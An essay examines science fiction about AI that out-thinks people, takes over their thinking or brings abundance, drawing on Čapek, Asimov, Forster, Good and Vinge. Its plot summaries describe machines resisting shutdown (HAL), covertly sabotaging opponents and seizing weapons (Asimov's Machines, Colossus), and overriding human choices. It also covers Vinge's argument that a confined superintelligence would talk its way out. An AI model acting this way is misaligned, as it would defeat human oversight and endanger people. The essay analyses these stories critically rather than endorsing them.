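# Science fiction about AI that replaces human thought or brings abundance: what the stories say, what people expect, and which fears hold up

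## The stories and how scholars have sorted them

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as understanding speech, translating or making decisions. Researchers coined the term in 1955, but stories about thinking machines are much older. According to the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, the oldest known story of anything similar is in Homer's *Iliad*, where the god of smithing has golden attendants who can think and speak. Modern science fiction keeps returning to two plots. In one, machines overtake the human intellect. In the other, people hand their thinking and work to machines and live in plenty, happily or in decline.

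The play that introduced the word "robot" deals with both replacement and abundance. Karel Čapek wrote it in 1920, Prague audiences saw it early in 1921, and it appeared in English as *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923). His Robots are workers of artificial flesh and bone, mass-produced in a factory, and the engineer who designed them left out everything that does not help them work. On the factory's island, the managers explain the business to a visitor, Helena Glory. A Robot costs 150 dollars, down from 10,000 fifteen years earlier, and replaces two and a half workmen. The price of goods has already fallen to a third of what it was. Harry Domin, the general manager, expects that in ten years goods will be "practically without price", that poverty will end, and that people will live only to perfect themselves. When Alquist, the company's builder, remarks that every worker in the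 world will then be unemployed, Domin agrees but does not take it as an objection.

Ten years later people have stopped having children. American workmen have smashed Robots, other people have armed Robots against the workmen, and governments have bought Robots as soldiers. Dr Gall, the chief scientist, tells Helena that people are becoming "superfluous". The universities petition for fewer Robots, but the shareholders refuse, governments want bigger armies, and manufacturers keep ordering Robots. Nobody dares propose a halt, because the Robots are too convenient. Then the Robots revolt. A Robot named Radius tells Helena that humans "do nothing but talk" and that he wants to be master over people. The Robots' manifesto orders them to kill all mankind and then go back to work.

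While they wait for the attack, the managers argue about whose fault it is. Gall confesses that he secretly made a few hundred Robots more irritable and more human. Busman, the business manager, thinks so few hardly matter. He blames the millions of ordinary Robots and the demand that led to their production, which no manager controlled. Alquist blames the dividends. A year later he is the last human alive. When a committee of Robots reports to him that nine million spindles are running day and night and that there is no more room for the goods, he asks whom the goods are for.

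Čapek combined three kinds of story that most later writers told separately. In overtaking stories, machines come to think better than people, whatever they then do. In outsourcing stories, people let machines think for them and lose the ability or the right to think for themselves. In abundance stories, machines supply nearly everything people want, so work becomes optional or disappears. All three assume that a machine can do what a human mind does, at least as well and far more cheaply. They differ in who controls the machines and what people still do. Domin imagines owners at leisure, while Radius imagines Robots in command and no place for people. In outsourcing stories, people may go on giving orders long after they lose the ability to judge the results.

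*R.U.R.* only sketches that last situation. Robots do the typing and staff the counting house, but human managers still run the firm and cook their own lunch, since the Robots have no sense of taste. People in the play lose their usefulness more than their skill.

### Some terms

Discussions of these stories use terms from both research and policy debate. Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. Čapek's Robots fall short of this, despite the boasts in their manifesto, because they cannot work out how to make more of themselves. Post-scarcity is a condition in which most goods are so cheap to make that nobody need go without, which is what Domin predicts. Obsolescence is the fear that people will no longer be needed, for work or for anything else.

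Cognitive offloading is using something outside the head, such as a notebook or an AI, to do part of a mental task. Everybody does it, mostly without harm, but in *R.U.R.* it goes wrong. The formula for making Robots exists only on paper, and when Helena burns both copies, Gall cannot reconstruct it from memory. Deskilling is losing a skill because a machine now does the task. Cognitive dependency goes further and means being unable to think something through without the machine.

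Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Gall's experiment is a well-intentioned failure of alignment, since Helena had asked for Robots to be made more human in the hope that they would not hate people. The closest present-day counterpart of the Robot clerk is the AI agent, which uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Gradual disempowerment is the argument that people could lose influence step by step, without a revolt, as institutions stop needing them. Even without its revolt, *R.U.R.* would illustrate something close to this argument, because shareholders, ministries and customers each have a reason to order more Robots.

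People can describe bad AI futures in detail but good ones only vaguely, a finding called the imagination gap. The play has the same gap. Domin describes paradise in a few sentences about corn, cloth and self-improvement, and no scene shows anybody living in it.

### Four hopes and the fears attached to them

The best-known attempt to classify these stories comes from Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal at the University of Cambridge. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), they surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and grouped what they found into four hopes, each paired with a fear. *Scary Robots* (2019), a companion paper on British public opinion by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, explains the pairs in plainer words.

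| Hope | Fear | How the one becomes the other |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer, healthier lives | Inhumanity | In pursuit of a longer life, a person becomes more machine than human |
| Ease: a life free of drudgery | Obsolescence | Freedom from work becomes being put out of work |
| Gratification: pleasure and company on demand | Alienation | People come to prefer machines to each other |
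| Dominance: power over others, and so security | Uprising | The machines' power turns on the people who wanted it |

Control links each hope to its fear, since a story reads as a hope while people feel in charge of the machine and as a fear once they lose control of it. Some independent evidence supports this. At a workshop for the Royal Society report, a researcher presented an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, in which control, or the loss of it, was a recurring motif in films about AI. The same theme had come up when the Society brought members of the public and scientists together to discuss machine learning.

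In a lecture at Cambridge, Dihal argues that control is hard to keep because a machine able to fulfil people's hopes needs humanlike qualities, which would also let it refuse. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018), a short history of imagined and real automata, describes a wish for beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". Dihal's explanation fits Radius in *R.U.R.* very well, but it is less secure as a claim about actual machines. A system might be highly capable without having anything like a will of its own, and it would take evidence to show whether capability brings disobedience.

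The word also covers both uprising, in which people lose control of the machines, and obsolescence, in which the machines may do exactly what their owners want and the people who own none lose control. *R.U.R.* has both. For most of the ten years between the first act and the revolt, the Robots obey perfectly, and the harm comes from what owners and governments order them to do.

Ease and obsolescence matter most for stories in which machines bring plenty or do people's thinking for them. Dominance and uprising matter most for stories in which machines overtake people. Gratification and alienation matter where people turn to a machine for the advice or company they once got from each other. The pair about immortality has little to do with who does the thinking or the work.

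The fear that people will forget how to think does not fit well anywhere in the scheme. For their questionnaire, Cave and colleagues described obsolescence as over-reliance on machines together with the replacement of humans in jobs, relationships and socialising. They conceded that this description combined obsolescence with alienation, although they had meant obsolescence to refer mainly to work. But over-reliance is a separate problem, because people can lose a skill without losing the job that required it, and vice versa. The fear that machines will overtake people also fits awkwardly, since a machine can surpass people intellectually without rising against them.

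### Sorting the machines

Cave and Dihal sorted hopes and fears about AI, while *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) sorts the AI characters themselves. Seven specialists from the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan (six critics and one writer) helped a team led by Hirotaka Osawa at the University of Tsukuba in Japan choose 115 characters from works published between 1912 and 2019. Fifty-five of the works came from Japan and 52 from the United States; 93 first appeared as novels and seven as films. The team scored each character on traits such as friendliness, consciousness, language, learning, human shape and connection to a network, then used a statistical procedure to group characters with similar scores.

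The characters fall into four types. The largest, with 46 characters, is the humanlike type, which includes Isaac Asimov's robots and the Japanese comic-book hero Astro Boy. Their most common task is housework. Another 26 are "buddies", which are conscious ships, cars and aircraft that work alongside a human, such as HAL 9000, the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The 25 "infrastructure" characters, including Skynet from the *Terminator* films, are networked systems that run buildings or whole societies. The remaining 18 are inflexible automatic machines with little language or consciousness.

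The infrastructure type is the most relevant to outsourced thinking, because it is the kind of machine a whole society relies on. It is also the newest type, with no example before 1970. In the paper's breakdown by period, it is the most common type after 1995, with 11 of 29 characters, but the text gives a total of 37 works for those years, so the exact share is doubtful. These systems are mostly friendly, averaging 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.84 for the humanlike characters. Osawa and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in friendliness between any of the types. This is weak evidence that the types are equally friendly, because the groups are small and the scores vary widely, but it does not support the idea that writers make the networked, impersonal machine the villain.

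The four types are a rough summary. The team maps them on two axes, intelligence and humanity, which together capture 43 percent of the variation in the scores. The counts also describe a curated list rather than the whole genre, including the count of 40 percent humanlike. The specialists wanted variety and originality, so where several characters resembled each other, they kept the original. A character that writers have copied a hundred times may therefore count once.

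### Beyond English, and other gaps

The pairs of hope and fear describe stories from the English-speaking West, as Cave and colleagues acknowledge. Osawa's sample, nearly half of it Japanese, is a partial check. In it, all four types appear in both Japanese and American fiction. But the paper gives no separate scores by country, so it cannot settle whether Japanese fiction is kinder to robots, as people often suppose. Osawa and colleagues warn that their results may reflect a Japanese background, and that other countries may show other trends.

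The more recent *Human-AI Relationships in Fiction* (2026), also from the University of Tsukuba, examines films, animation, literature and games, and describes AI as a tool, a supporter, a companion and, in some cases, an equal partner. An equal partner is hard to place among Cave and Dihal's pairs, where the machine either serves people or threatens them. The Cambridge centre where Cave and Dihal did their work has continued it through Global AI Narratives, which CFI's *AI Narratives* page lists as the successor to the British project. For now, most of the categories in use come from English-language work, and claims about what "humanity" fears from AI usually rest on a much narrower set of books and films.

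Who picks the works matters as much as the language. Scholars and critics chose both collections, in which a widely seen film can count for no more than an obscure novel. Writers are an unrepresentative group too. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, the researcher Beth Singler says that most AI narratives are written "for and by young, white men", and adds that dystopia can be fun. The Royal Society report points out that film and television need bodies, and that storytelling in general favours human actors in human dramas. A robot with a gun is easier to film than an office whose staff slowly forget how to check the computer's figures, so fiction probably doesn't give the two dangers their proper weights.

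Čapek did not write *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* as a forecast. When London critics focused on the Robots, he replied that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", as quoted in Seton Hill University's guide to the play.

### When a fear has substance

How often a fear turns up in stories therefore does not show whether it is justified. Three questions are more useful. Is there a known chain of causes that someone can spell out and check? Has the feared outcome happened outside fiction and the laboratory? How large is the effect, and how easily can people undo it?

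Some parts of *R.U.R.* hold up better than others. The play never explains why human births end; Helena asks Gall for the reason and he does not know. It does give a plausible mechanism for the refusal to stop making Robots, because owners profit, armies compete and customers like the convenience. The economic and political record may show whether real institutions behave this way over AI. Čapek chose an extreme ending, with mankind dead and the formula burnt, and nothing in the plot indicates how likely that is compared with milder outcomes, such as a decade of hardship for clerks.

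A controlled experiment can show how an effect works without showing how large it is in ordinary life. An incident report shows that something happened at least once, but it gives no rate unless somebody also counted the times when nothing went wrong. There is only argument about futures that nobody has observed, and argument can explain how harm might occur and perhaps give a reason to think it would be permanent. The lack of evidence is not a reason to dismiss such a fear, particularly if nobody could reverse the effect by the time evidence arrived.

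## Stories in which machines out-think people

The idea that machines will overtake the human mind is about eighty years older than the electronic computer. According to the history *Babbage Meets Darwin*, the English writer Samuel Butler read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* while living in New Zealand. In June 1863 he sent a letter signed "Cellarius" to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, describes machinery as a new kingdom of life. In Butler's account, all machines descend from the lever, as animals descend from simpler animals, and people do the selecting by keeping and improving the machines that serve them best. He contrasts the "gigantic strides" of machinery with the slow progress of animals and plants. He also argues that people are making machines increasingly self-regulating, and he expects this power to become for machines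 what intellect has been for humans, eventually making people the inferior race.

Butler's machines have no jealousy, avarice or ambition, and they treat people kindly, much as people treat horses and dogs. He even suggests that tame humans will be better off than wild ones, because machines need people to feed, repair and build them. But he admits that machines may one day reproduce alone, and that people will work towards this because it suits them. The machines would then no longer have that reason to be kind.

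The letter is partly a joke, and it ends with a call to destroy every machine at once. Butler answers that if anyone objects that this is impossible, people must already be slaves. This argument is weak, because people could not give up wheat either, and wheat does not rule them. Dependence makes a thing hard to remove, but the thing would also have to make its own choices to rule people.

Butler expanded the letter in 1865 and later worked it into his novel *Erewhon* (1872), as he explains in a preface to the book. The narrator finds a country whose people fought a civil war over machinery and then destroyed everything invented in the previous 271 years. They had been persuaded by a scholar's treatise, *The Book of the Machines*. The scholar imagines someone looking at the young earth, when it was a hot ball with a cooling crust, and wrongly concluding that it could never produce conscious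 life. He argues that we could be just as wrong to assume that later machines won't be conscious because present ones aren't. He also answers the objection that machines can't reproduce without people. Red clover needs the bumblebee to reproduce, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system, and machines may use people in the same way.

Another Erewhonian writer replies that machines are extra limbs, so better machines make people more capable. The Erewhonians ignore him, but his view has lasted, and most later writers have had to decide whether a thinking machine is a rival to the people who use it or a part of them.

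### Machines that rule

Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) takes place in 2052, when four giant computers, the Machines, run the world economy. Humans can no longer follow their calculations. Mathematicians designed an electronic brain, used it to design a more complicated one, and arrived at the Machines after ten such steps. Then small errors appear. A steel company produces too much and a canal falls behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, suspects sabotage by the Society for Humanity, a movement that opposes the Machines, and wants to suppress the group.

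Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, tells Byerley that the Machines made the errors on purpose. Each error slightly harmed someone connected with the Society. The First Law forbids Asimov's robots to harm a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Calvin concludes that the Machines now apply this law to humanity as a whole. Humanity would suffer without them, so they protect themselves first, as gently as they can. Managers can't resist by ignoring the Machines' advice, because the Machines allow for this and adjust their next instructions. Byerley is horrified, but Calvin replies that economic forces and the climate have always decided humanity's future.

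On one reading of the rule, the Machines in this story do what their makers built them to do, yet people still lose control. Calvin cannot check whether that reading is right. She infers the Machines' benevolence from a pattern of small setbacks to their opponents, but she would see much the same pattern if their only goal were to stay in power.

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), computers take power by a cruder means, control of nuclear weapons. Dellinger (2019) summarises the plot in *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones*. Charles Forbin builds Colossus, a computer that will respond automatically to a nuclear attack on the United States of North America. He has misgivings, but the president is eager. The Soviet Union switches on a similar machine, Guardian, and the two computers link up despite efforts to stop them, giving them joint control of the world's nuclear weapons. Colossus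 destroys Los Angeles. Attempts to sabotage it fail, and saboteurs who are caught are killed. Colossus predicts that Forbin will come to respect and love it, and he answers "Never!" In the 1974 sequel, a sect worships it.

Colossus is very clever, but its power comes mainly from the missiles, which the president gave it and had no way to take back. A much less intelligent computer with the same weapons and protection could also hold the world hostage. The novel therefore combines two separate fears, one of superhuman intelligence and one of handing over weapons to a machine.

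The film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* keeps the plot. When the two governments cut the link between the computers, the machines fire missiles until the governments restore it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction entry *Colossus, the Forbin Project* gives the film's message as "better to be human and idiotic" than to surrender to machines. Jones was less firm about this in the third novel, where Martians threaten the earth's oxygen and people have to switch Colossus back on. It remains humanity's guardian until people can learn to guard themselves.

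### Machines that turn on people

In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL 9000 runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter. It reports a fault that does not exist, the two astronauts who are awake discuss disconnecting it, and HAL reads their lips. It then kills four of the five people on board. The film never explains the original error, but Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with the director Stanley Kubrick, does in his novel of the same name. HAL's designers built it to report information truthfully, but the mission's planners ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from the astronauts. HAL cannot reconcile the two and malfunctions, then kills when it is threatened with disconnection. People can still stop the machine, though doing so is dangerous. The last astronaut climbs into HAL's memory and pulls out the modules by hand.

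Skynet, in *The Terminator* (1984), is a network of defence computers connected to everything. A soldier from the future explains that it "got smart", judged all people a threat, including those on its own side, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. It starts a nuclear war and builds machines to hunt the survivors.

The two films imply different remedies. Clarke's HAL is not hostile to people in general, and consistent orders might have prevented the deaths. Skynet has classed everyone as an enemy, so better orders would come too late, and the only protection is to keep such a system away from the weapons or to defeat it. The film barely explains why Skynet does this, but its task was defence, and one could see its decision as a military program applying "threat" too widely. Neither film gives a reason to think that intelligence by itself produces hatred.

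Skynet also does badly for a superior mind. By 2029 the human resistance is winning, so Skynet sends a killer back in time. An action film needs a war that people can win, and they probably couldn't win one against a machine that really could out-think them.

### Machines that leave people behind

In *Golem XIV* (1981), by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, the American armed forces spend a fortune on a series of supercomputers for planning strategy. One of them, Golem XIV, finds war trivial and instead lectures to scientists on the human species and on its own kind of mind. It then falls silent, and its listeners can only guess why. Another machine, Honest Annie, does not bother to talk to people.

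Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) is a love story with the same outcome. Theodore, a lonely man who writes letters for other people, falls in love with Samantha, the operating system on his computer. She learns from everything she reads and from other operating systems, and is soon having thousands of conversations at once. When he asks, she tells him she is in love with 641 others. She compares their relationship to a book she loves but now reads so slowly that the words are far apart. Then all the operating systems leave, and nobody can make them stay. Their departure causes grief but no other harm.

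Ted Chiang's "Catching Crumbs from the Table" appeared in the journal *Nature* in June 2000. He wrote it as an editorial in a future issue, 25 years after anyone last submitted original research. The superior minds in this story are "metahumans" rather than machines. Their parents chose genetic enhancement for them, and they share findings in a form that ordinary brains cannot take in. Human scientists now interpret metahuman work, sometimes by taking apart its products to see how they function. Few parents still choose the enhancement, because they would not be able to understand their child.

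Ordinary people benefit from the metahumans' discoveries, so they lose purpose and understanding more than comfort. Steven Silver, in Black Gate's *Birthday Reviews*, reads the story as an acceptance of evolution more than a warning. Chiang's editorial writers do take some comfort in knowing that ordinary humans invented the technology that produced the metahumans. Because the superior minds are human, the story is evidence that people fear being outclassed by anyone, human or machine. It would need few changes if an AI did the research instead.

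In all three works, people are free to carry on as before. Nobody has taken anything from them by force, so there is nobody to fight, and fiction's usual remedies, such as pulling the plug or leading a resistance, would not help.

### Good's explosion and Vinge's wall

Scientists read this kind of fiction, and some wrote it. In 1951 the British computing pioneer Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012) and that people should at some stage expect them to take control, citing *Erewhon* as the model.

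The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, explained how machines might come to out-think people. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. It defines the machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave the human mind far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good found it curious that this point was so seldom made outside science fiction, and added that "it is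 sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously" (reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*).

Asimov had described almost the same process fifteen years earlier, with his ten generations of brains designing brains. Good made it into an argument, but the argument has a gap. A machine's ability to design a better machine doesn't guarantee that the next one will be much better, or ready soon. Each improvement may be harder to find than the one before, and testing a design may take materials and time that no amount of thinking can replace. Good knew that the process might stall. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he discussed a possible ceiling on machine intelligence and thought it "odds on" that there was none. An associate editor of the book added a note that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good AI for a long time.

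Good's dates were also wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before the end of the century. These misses count against his forecasting, but they don't show whether the mechanism would work once a machine was good enough at design.

The 1962 chapter also contains much of the plot of *Colossus*, four years before the novel. Good supposes that America and Russia build the first two machines, which meet at a summit, perhaps by satellite, and decide to merge. He cheerfully calls this "a possible route to world government." Jones may never have read the chapter, since the Cold War could have suggested the idea to anyone. Good's link with *2001* is more direct if *I. J. Good*, on the website You On AI, is right that he advised Kubrick on supercomputers for the film. By then the fear had reached businessmen. Burck (1964),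 in the *Fortune* article *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, listed three major worries about computers, one of which was that they would become so intelligent and creative that most people would be humiliatingly inferior.

In an autobiographical note from 1998, written in the third person, Good said he now suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction". He thought international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines, and he compared humanity to lemmings. James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, found the note among Good's papers and quotes it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good's account of the explosion had not changed, but he no longer trusted that anyone would be able to insist on docile machines. *R.U.R.* had already dramatised that worry in 1920 with its armies and shareholders.

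Vernor Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction novelist. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted that the technology to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He used "the Singularity" for the moment when such minds start to drive progress, after which existing models of the future stop working. He thought AI was only one route to superhuman intelligence, since computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might become superhuman through close links with computers, or biologists might improve the brain. Chiang's metahumans are an example of the last route, and the two that join people with computers resemble the second Erewhonian writer's view of machines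 as extra limbs. Vinge's notes cite fiction alongside science, including Greg Bear's *Blood Music*, Frank Herbert's *Dune* and two stories of his own.

Vernor Vinge thought that I. J. Good had missed the most disturbing consequence of an ultraintelligent machine, which is that it would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also doubted that anyone could keep one locked up. He asks the reader to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. While the prisoner plans for ten years, the masters get through about five minutes of thought, and sooner or later the prisoner will give them some "helpful advice" that leads to freedom. Vinge argued that building in rules like Asimov's would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and competitors would build the unrestricted version.

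Both arguments rest on assumptions. The prisoner has to want to leave, and the masters have to act on advice they have not had time to understand. The point about competition is a prediction about how companies and governments will behave, so it can be checked against what they do. Vinge also described how he might be wrong altogether. If engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex hardware, computers would stop improving, and people would live in something like a golden age without further progress.

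Vinge wrote that novelists who tried to work out in detail what technology might do had run into "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now careful extrapolation led to something unknowable quite soon. A writer can give a character a faster mind or a better memory than their own, but cannot write down thoughts they are unable to have. Vinge called a human-like mind running very fast "weakly" superhuman, and used "strong" superhumanity for a mind that differs in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years might never arrive at one human insight. He said that most speculation uses the weak version.

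The stories support his view. Colossus and Skynet threaten and retaliate in ways that any general would understand. Asimov and Chiang keep the superior minds out of view and show people working out what has happened to them. Jonze has Samantha leave once she has something to say that Theodore could not follow. Lem goes furthest by writing whole lectures in Golem's voice, but Golem also falls silent in the end. The armed, talkative machine with a plan that people can grasp is therefore popular partly because it is possible to write, and its popularity is poor evidence that a superior machine would behave that way.

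| Work | Route to superiority | Motive | Fate of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Darwin Among the Machines*, *Erewhon* | Human selection improves machines faster than nature improves people | None needed | Well-treated domestic animals, unless they destroy the machines first |
| "The Evitable Conflict" | Ten generations of brains designing better brains | Protecting humanity as a whole | Peace and plenty, with no say in the future |
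| *Colossus* | Command of nuclear weapons and a link with Guardian | Preventing war | Obedience, later worship |
| *2001* | Control of the ship; HAL is quick but fallible | Completing the mission under conflicting orders | Four deaths, then a survivor disconnects HAL |
| *The Terminator* | Defence computers become intelligent suddenly | Removing a threat | Nuclear war, then a resistance that is winning |
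| *Golem XIV* | A series of ever larger military computers | Understanding | A few lectures, then silence |
| *Her* | Learning from experience and from other systems | Curiosity and growth | Heartbreak, and ordinary life |
| "Catching Crumbs from the Table" | Genetic enhancement of humans | Research | Interpreting discoveries they could not have made |

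## Stories of outsourced thinking and of plenty

Machines can take over people's thinking without being cleverer than people, as long as they are convenient and people fall out of practice. Writers have told versions of this story for more than a century, and they disagree about what goes wrong. In some stories people lose a skill. In others they keep the skill but aren't allowed to use it, or nobody needs them any more. In still others the machines work well and their owners cause the trouble. Iain M. Banks wrote for 25 years about a civilisation where relying on machines mostly works.

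### People who can no longer do it themselves

*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) imagines humanity living underground, each person in a small hexagonal room with buttons for food, music, a bath or a doctor. Vashti, the main character, knows several thousand people and almost never meets one. She gives ten-minute lectures on music through a screen and spends much of her day collecting "ideas". When she does not know what to do, she looks up which button to press in the Book of the Machine. Her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the earth, begs her to visit him in person, and she reluctantly takes an airship. As the passengers board, a man drops his Book. The floor of his room would have raised it, but the gangway cannot. He feels the muscles of his arm and leaves the Book lying there, and Vashti treads on its pages.

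Kuno tells her that he has been to the surface without a permit. He trained his muscles by pacing the railway platform outside his room until he could climb an old ventilation shaft. The Machine's repair system dragged him back, and the authorities have threatened him with "Homelessness", which means being put out in the open air to die.

Forster's Machine fails gradually after the people who understood it have died. They left full directions, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion, and there is "not one who understood the monster as a whole". The first faults are small. Gasps interrupt the music, the bath water stinks and the poetry machine produces bad rhymes. Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus and asks how she can complain about the Committee, which tells her to do so through the Committee. After a while people stop noticing the faults, and Vashti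 comes to hear the gasps as part of the tune. By the time the beds fail to appear, the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair, and nobody can fix it.

One could look for each of these steps in a real organisation: specialists each know a part, users get used to bad service and stop reporting it, and the repair system depends on the thing it repairs. Convenience is a less convincing cause of the physical decline, because the authorities have bred weak people on purpose. They kill babies who look likely to grow strong and refuse Kuno permission to become a father.

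Intellectual life in Forster's story declines without coercion. After the authorities abolish the respirators that people need on the surface, lecturers who speak about the sea compile their lectures from older ones, and audiences find them just as stimulating. One celebrated speaker warns against "first-hand ideas" and advises people to study the French Revolution through ten successive commentators. The Central Committee announces changes that most people already want.

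Critics mostly ignored Forster's 1909 story for much of the twentieth century, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books*. The story also fits awkwardly into Osawa's classification of AI characters, which has no infrastructure machine before 1970. Forster's Machine feeds, houses and connects a whole planet, although it has no personality to score.

In "Twilight" (1934), the American writer John W. Campbell imagined people who depend on machines that don't break down. A time traveller describes the earth seven million years from now. Machines still run the cities flawlessly, including empty ones, and nobody remembers how to stop them. The few remaining people are gentle and bewildered, and they have lost their curiosity. Instead of trying to teach them, the traveller orders the machines to build a curious machine before he leaves. Better maintenance would not restore the people's curiosity,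 though it would have saved Vashti, at least for a time.

Isaac Asimov's "The Feeling of Power" (1958) is a comedy about recovering a lost skill. In a distant future at war with the planet Deneb, computers design other computers and nobody can do arithmetic. Myron Aub, a low-grade technician, studies ancient machines to work out how they multiplied, then learns to do it on paper. Generals and politicians check his answers on a pocket computer and can hardly believe them. They name the method "graphitics" and, because people are cheaper than computers, plan to build missiles with human pilots. Aub is horrified and kills himself. At his funeral, his supervisor multiplies nine by seven in his mind and thinks with satisfaction, "The computer is in my own head."

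Asimov's joke depends on the fact that recovering a skill gives people back some independence from machines but no say over how their rulers use the skill. Pilots in Aub's society would have been safer if nobody had relearned how to multiply.

Pixar's film *WALL-E* (2008) has a happier ending. A corporation, Buy n Large, has buried the earth in rubbish and sent its customers on a five-year space cruise that has lasted seven centuries. The passengers float in reclining chairs, looking at screens while robots bring them liquid meals. Their bones have weakened, and they are too heavy to walk. The ship's autopilot refuses to take them home because centuries ago the head of the corporation decided that the earth could not be saved and ordered the autopilots to stay away. When a robot brings back a living plant, the captain wants to return. "I don't want to survive," he tells the autopilot. "I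 want to live." He gets to his feet and switches it off by hand, and the closing pictures show people learning to farm with the robots' help.

Seven hundred years of idleness would probably be harder to undo than the film suggests, but its idea of what recovery needs is sensible. The captain learns what soil, farms and dancing are by questioning the ship's computer, so the knowledge has survived outside people's heads. Aub finds it in old machines, and Kuno believes that exiles on the surface still know how to live there. Campbell's people also have machines full of knowledge, but they have no wish to ask them anything. Recovery therefore needs both surviving knowledge and people who want to learn it.

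### People who may not, and people who need not

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), people are still capable. Underhill sells household robots in a small American town when a competitor arrives with sleek black "humanoids" from another planet. The humanoids charge no money but take a person's property in exchange for their work. Their one rule is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". They take over driving because it is dangerous, remove sharp tools, forbid most sports, and fit Underhill's house with doors that he cannot open himself. His daughter gives up the violin because she will never play as well as they do. The humanoids treat unhappiness as another harm and cure it with drugs or brain surgery.

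The humanoids' inventor, an old man named Sledge, lodges with Underhill. His earlier discoveries had led to a terrible war, so he built the humanoids to protect people from themselves and made their central controls safe from human interference. He now wants to destroy them but cannot. The humanoids operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful and no longer believes he invented them. Underhill tells them he is happy too, because he has seen what happens to people who are not.

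This alignment failure involves no malfunction. The humanoids follow the rule, but "obey" and "guard" conflict whenever a person wants to take a risk, and Sledge left nobody able to say which should take priority. The Machines in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" apply a similar rule to humanity as a whole and leave individuals fairly free, while Williamson's humanoids apply it to each person separately and so have to supervise everyone all the time. The story is strongest as a warning about Sledge's second decision, to make the rule impossible to change, because a badly worded rule does limited damage if people can change it.

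In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952), engineers in Ilium, New York, once recorded the hand movements of a skilled machinist, Rudy Hertz, on tape, and the tape now runs the lathes. Machines test everyone's intelligence and sort a small number of people into engineering and management. Most other men can choose between the army and a public works corps nicknamed the "Reeks and Wrecks". They have houses, appliances and medical care, but nothing to do that matters. A visiting shah keeps mistaking them for slaves, and later suggests that somebody ask the government's giant computer what people are for.

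The engineer Paul Proteus, who helped make the recording of Hertz, joins a rebellion, and crowds smash the machines of Ilium. Within hours, people in the ruins gather happily around a man repairing a soft-drink machine. The rebellion's leaders see that mechanization will start again, and they surrender. Vonnegut's people still have their skills and love using them. They want to be useful, but one of the most satisfying things they can do is build the machines that leave them with nothing useful to do.

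The novel leaves out the possibility that people might find purpose in things nobody pays them for. Hertz's generation had learned to value itself by its work. Vonnegut doesn't show how children who never expected a job would feel, so his novel is at most evidence about the transition.

Frederik Pohl made fun of abundance in "The Midas Plague" (1954). Robots produce so much that the government requires people to use it up. The poor live in mansions and must get through heavy quotas of food, clothes and entertainment, while the rich are allowed to live in small houses and work. Morey Fry, who has married into a higher class, falls behind on his quotas and secretly sets his robots to wear out his clothes and drink his whisky. When the authorities find out, they decide to have everyone's robots do the same.

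This gets the economics backwards, because a government with too many goods could simply make fewer. Pohl needs readers to accept that the factories must never slow down. But he does recognize that cheap goods do not by themselves free anyone's time, a distinction Čapek's Harry Domin had missed, and that an institution can keep demanding effort after the reason for it has gone.

### Whoever owns the machines

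Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) takes place thousands of years after a revolt against thinking machines, the Butlerian Jihad, whose name recalls Samuel Butler. An old woman from a powerful religious order tells the young hero that people once "turned their thinking over to machines" in the hope of becoming free, but that this "only permitted other men with machines to enslave them". In her account the masters were human, although readers often remember the revolt as a war against robots.

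After the revolt, a commandment forbade making a machine in the likeness of a human mind. In place of such machines, Herbert imagined schools that train "Mentats" to do the work of computers in their heads, and other orders that train navigators and political advisers. Lost mental skills have come back stronger than before. Yet the people of *Dune* live under an emperor and feudal lords, and very few of them ever receive the training. Banning the machines removed only one of the ways a few people could rule the rest.

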